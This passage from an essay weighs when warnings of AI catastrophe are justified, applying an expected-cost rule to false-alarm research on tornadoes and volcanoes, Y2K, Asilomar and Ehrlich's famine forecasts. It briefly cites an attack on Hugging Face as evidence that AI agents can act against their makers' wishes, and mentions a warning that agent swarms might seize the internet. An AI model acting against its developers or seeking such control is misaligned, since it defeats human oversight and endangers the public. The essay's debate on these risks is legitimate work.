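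Suppose a harm has a 1 percent chance of happening and would destroy 1,000 units of something people value. Precautions would use up 5 units and avert 60 percent of the loss. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 6 units, which is more than 5, so people should act. They will nearly always feel foolish afterwards, because 99 in 100 such warnings are false alarms. But over 100 warnings, they would use up 500 units and save 600 on average.

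But the margin is small, and false alarms can eliminate it. Suppose that after many false alarms, a fifth of the people who used to take precautions stop doing so, so *e* falls from 0.6 to 0.48.

| | Expected benefit | Cost | Does acting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People respond as before | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| A fifth stop responding, cost unchanged | 4.8 | 5 | No |
| A fifth stop responding, cost falls by a fifth | 4.8 | 4 | Yes |

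The third row matters because people who ignore a warning often avoid the cost of obeying it. The verdict reverses only when most of the cost is fixed, as with a government agency that costs the same whether or not companies listen to it. Someone deciding whether to issue a warning also has to count its effect on later warnings, which the rule leaves out unless *C* includes it. Huang would add the harm that fear does, such as leading a student to skip college. He is right that this harm belongs in *C*, but it has to be weighed against the warning's benefit before it counts as an objection.

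Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, applied the same reasoning to volcanoes. They calculated what would have happened if people had stayed away whenever a computer model, using records of ground tremors, forecast a high enough risk of eruption. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that each false alarm would cost $500,000 and that one missed eruption in five would cause a $20 million loss. Acting on the forecasts would have cut total costs by 36 percent. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, it would have cut losses by about 90 percent despite 40 false alarms.

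At another New Zealand volcano, Ruapehu, two minor eruptions in the study period hurt nobody. Towards the end of that period, the running cost of precautions was higher than the cost of doing nothing, so anyone looking back then would have called the alarms a waste. Ardid and colleagues answer that the quiet years were partly luck, because an eruption in the ski season could have killed many people, and that risk can build up in such years. This is a sound reply for a volcano, which has a known history of erupting. It is more dangerous when applied to AI, because someone warning of catastrophe could use it to explain away any number of quiet years.

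The researchers also assumed that people would obey every alert, including the forty-first at Ontake, which means they held *e* in the rule fixed.

### Whether people stop listening

The best-known evidence that people stop listening to warnings after false alarms comes from American tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

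An effect of that size could change the result of the worked example, where precautions leave 40 percent of the loss in place. If that remainder grew by 12 percent, *e* would fall to about 0.55 and acting would still be worthwhile, but if it grew by 29 percent, *e* would fall to 0.48 and acting would not be worthwhile.

But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings, so they had no direct evidence that false alarms made people trust warnings less, as Black and Ashley point out in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* (2011). Later researchers asked residents and got mixed results.

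For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. Yet a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict residents' estimates of it. It is hard to see how people could lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they had not noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

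*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms discourage people from taking shelter from tornadoes, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and nearly a third of the people surveyed lived in counties where no warning in five years had preceded a confirmed tornado. Neither the actual rate of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to do so. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a Japanese study of 419 people, found that perceived false alarms had no significant effect on protective action during a tropical storm in 2023.

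In an experiment at the University of Washington, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disasters, presented the result as the first evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against that idea. Both descriptions have some basis. Volunteers made worse decisions when false alarms were very frequent, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference.

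The cry-wolf effect occurs in some conditions, but it is weaker and less reliable than the fable suggests. Tsunami warnings are often false alarms, but Ardid and colleagues note that people still evacuate. They conclude that trust in the institution and how it explains risk may matter more than the number of alarms.

This offers AI leaders little reassurance. Only about a quarter of Americans have much trust in them, whereas most people have no reason to suspect a weather service of exaggerating storms for its own gain. Trust also recovers when a warning proves correct, but no one would survive to see a warning of extinction come true. Any such warning whose date passes will look like a false alarm. Only smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could restore belief in the warnings. People who lose trust may delay acting rather than ignore a warning altogether. A resident of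 Carnation, a town whose emergency siren has often sounded by mistake, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real. If governments responded to AI warnings in the same way, they could lose years.

### An unknown probability

The decision rule works for volcanoes because people have seen them erupt and can estimate the probability, *p*. Nobody knows *p* for extinction by AI, and the loss, *L*, is so large that the rule favors acting on almost any *p*. With 8 billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of 8,000 lives. A person who also counts future generations can make that figure as large as they like, and so use the rule to justify any precaution.

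Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could defend an estimate to a sceptic.

Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past ones, but an AI catastrophe has no similar cases to count. We can't learn from the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of superintelligent machines. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a large asteroid impact because they have a theory and have seen thousands of small impacts. No such theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In 2022 a forecasting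 tournament asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of predicting world events well, for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another.

| | Lower quarter of answers ends at | Middle answer | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Almost 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

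Given the losses and costs in the worked example, acting is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.83 percent. The median AI expert would therefore act, and the median superforecaster would not.

A good track record can't show that someone's estimate of a rare disaster is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better by one common scoring method, and about a trillion by another. This undermines Huang's objection as well as the forecasts, because Hinton's bad record on radiologists can't show that his estimate of a rare disaster is wrong either.

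Hinton calls estimates like his a "wild guess" and says there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability. Huang has not acknowledged similar uncertainty about his "0% chance" that the world ends by 2030, although he gave the figure while calling doomsday predictions irresponsible and unscientific (Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not support his figure. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a count would probably produce a very low estimate, but only for today's technology.

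Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. On this view, only those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. The disagreement depends largely on this step, which assumes that building more powerful AI is the default and that any interference needs defending. Someone who believes that AI companies are endangering everyone else without their consent would put the burden on the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That claim requires comparing two probabilities that they argue nobody can estimate.

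In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes separating what the evidence supports from what it fails to rule out. Suppose you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6. As many as four faces could have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star, but that number wouldn't show that you haven't seen the other three.

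An expert who gives a 25 percent chance of extinction might have strong evidence, with 25 percent for catastrophe and 75 percent against. Or the expert might have almost no evidence, with 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against, and the rest unknown. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. This would make the debate more honest, though it would not tell anyone what to do. In the second case, an official who counted only the evidence for catastrophe would do nothing, while one who counted everything the evidence had not ruled out would do almost anything to prevent catastrophe.

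### Reasons that need no precise number

Preparation takes time, which is one reason to act without knowing *p*. If safety rules take five years to develop and the first clear sign of danger comes two years before the harm, a government that waits for the sign will finish the rules three years too late. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare this to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire.

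They also quote two replies. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that designing protections against a machine nobody understands is like trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. His objection was reasonable then, but it is much weaker now that researchers can study agents that attack real companies. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected AI to fail in smaller ways before it failed catastrophically, and people to learn from the smaller failures. The attack on Hugging Face fits the first part of his prediction, but learning from such failures depends on companies and governments changing what they do, so the prediction gives them little reason to relax.

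Early warnings can also be justified because some mistakes are permanent. A country that slows AI development needlessly can speed up again, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Delay also does permanent harm, however, to people such as patients who die before AI helps to find a treatment, and a badly designed agency may outlive the fear that led to its creation. Irreversibility is a good argument for a pause with a fixed end or a clear condition for lifting it, but a poor one for a permanent ban.

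Lead time and irreversibility still depend partly on probability for their force as reasons to warn early. An alien invasion would also be permanent and require long preparation, and governments rightly spend almost nothing on it. Before either reason can count for much, someone has to give a believable account of how the harm would happen and some evidence for its early steps. The case for an AI catastrophe meets that test better than the case for an alien invasion does, whatever the exact probability of catastrophe.

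The easiest measures to defend are those that would be worth having even if no catastrophe came. Securing models against theft, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers would all help against ordinary crime and carelessness. If those benefits alone justify a measure, it satisfies the rule even if *p* is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind and so, in effect, does Huang. Dina reports that Huang supported outside safety auditors, one of the ideas in a letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories. He also told Klein that if the laboratories could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He said that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into checking its designs, whereas most AI laboratories put 80 percent into making models more capable.

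This agreement does not extend to the expensive proposals. Auditors and incident reports might prevent only a small part of the worst harm, but a long slowdown or an international treaty would cost more than its ordinary benefits are worth. To judge those two proposals, people still have to decide how seriously to take *p*.

### The year 2000, Asilomar and the famines of the 1970s

Those who warn about AI often cite the year 2000 computer bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Businesses and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed.

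When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, we can tell prevention from a false alarm by looking at what people had not repaired. Engineers who set computers' clocks forward before 2000 saw programs fail, so the year 2000 fault was real. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield missed the fault and miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But Italy and several other countries prepared late, spent far less than the United States, and also had few serious failures. They depended less on old computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made elsewhere. Even so, some of the American spending was probably unnecessary, and the consultants who sold the repairs stood to gain from alarm.

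The comparison between the year 2000 bug and AI fails at the most important point, because nobody has an agreed cure for AI that pursues the wrong goals. People knew the bug's date, cause and cure, and anyone with a computer could test for it. There will also be no world without precautions to compare with ours, so it will be hard to tell afterwards what the precautions against AI achieved.

The 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California is closer to the AI case, because the scientists there did not know whether the danger was real. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and feared they might create a new disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, then met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that were stricter for experiments thought to be riskier. The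 US government issued rules based on their proposals in 1976. The feared epidemic never came, and the government began to relax the rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the 1974 request, later regretted it. Yet the precautions caused little more than delay and inconvenience, and researchers used the time to learn that most of the experiments were safe. Asilomar is the best example of a justified warning about a harm that did not happen, and the loosening of the rules is as instructive as the pause. But Asilomar depended on conditions that AI lacks. The scientists could test the danger in small, contained experiments, and most of them relied on government grants that officials could withhold. AI companies finance themselves, and each can expect to lose customers to rivals if it stops.

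Critics prefer the example of Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," he wrote at the start of *The Population Bomb* (1968), predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. Farmers planted new, high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and food production grew faster than the population.

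The preparedness paradox doesn't explain why this forecast failed, because plant breeders had developed those varieties before Ehrlich's book appeared, and India harvested a record wheat crop the year it was published. Ehrlich also endorsed a plan to stop sending food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving, including India. In the decision rule, *e* would have been negative, because acting on the warning would have caused the deaths it predicted. The missed date did not make him reconsider, and in 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic.

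Ehrlich's example shows how an expert can assume a trend will continue, overlook the ways people adapt, and then recommend drastic measures with great confidence. Hinton made a milder version of the same mistake about radiologists. But Ehrlich's example is less useful for judging warnings of extinction. Hunger develops over months, while others can see it and send food, and governments had centuries of harvests and famines to learn from. A first loss of control over AI might give people neither the time nor the experience to adapt.

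### What to expect from someone who warns

A person who warns of a large harm should state how likely it is and what the estimate is based on. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people trusted and followed advice more when it came with a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But their probabilities came from weather forecasts, and a number with no such basis can mislead. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is misleading unless the words "wild guess" are attached. A speaker who has no basis for a number can describe the evidence for and against the harm, as Lohn suggests, and say what remains unknown.

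The warning should also include a date or range of dates and the conditions under which it would count as wrong. Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the internet is better than most in this respect because it has a deadline, but he didn't name a test that would show whether he was right. When the danger is continuous, it may be more honest to give a level of risk than a date. Ardid and colleagues recommend following the example of fire-danger signs, which warn people to be careful today without predicting a fire.

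If a warning doesn't explain how the harm would happen, outsiders can judge it only by the speaker's reputation. Ball complained that Coxon, when CNN asked him how AI could kill everyone, told viewers to think about the attack on Hugging Face. That attack is evidence for one early step, that agents can act against their makers' wishes. Coxon should also have explained the steps that could lead from such an attack to human extinction. Setting them out would also let people notice if those steps stopped happening.

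The speaker should disclose any financial interest in the warning, including shares in the company concerned and the rules it is seeking. A viewer who hears that AI could wipe out office jobs may not know that the speaker sells software to do them, even if this may seem too obvious for an executive to mention. Disclosure helps the audience judge how much independent evidence to ask for, but it does not make the claim more likely to be true.

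Finally, a speaker whose warning proves wrong should say so as publicly as he gave it. Hinton admitted his error about radiologists, which was more than Ehrlich offered, but he did so in 2025, about four years after his first deadline passed. That was too late for a student who had already chosen another specialty. The same duty applies to people who reassure the public. If an AI system causes a catastrophe before 2030 that falls short of ending the world, Huang's forecast will still be literally correct, but he should admit that it gave people the wrong idea.
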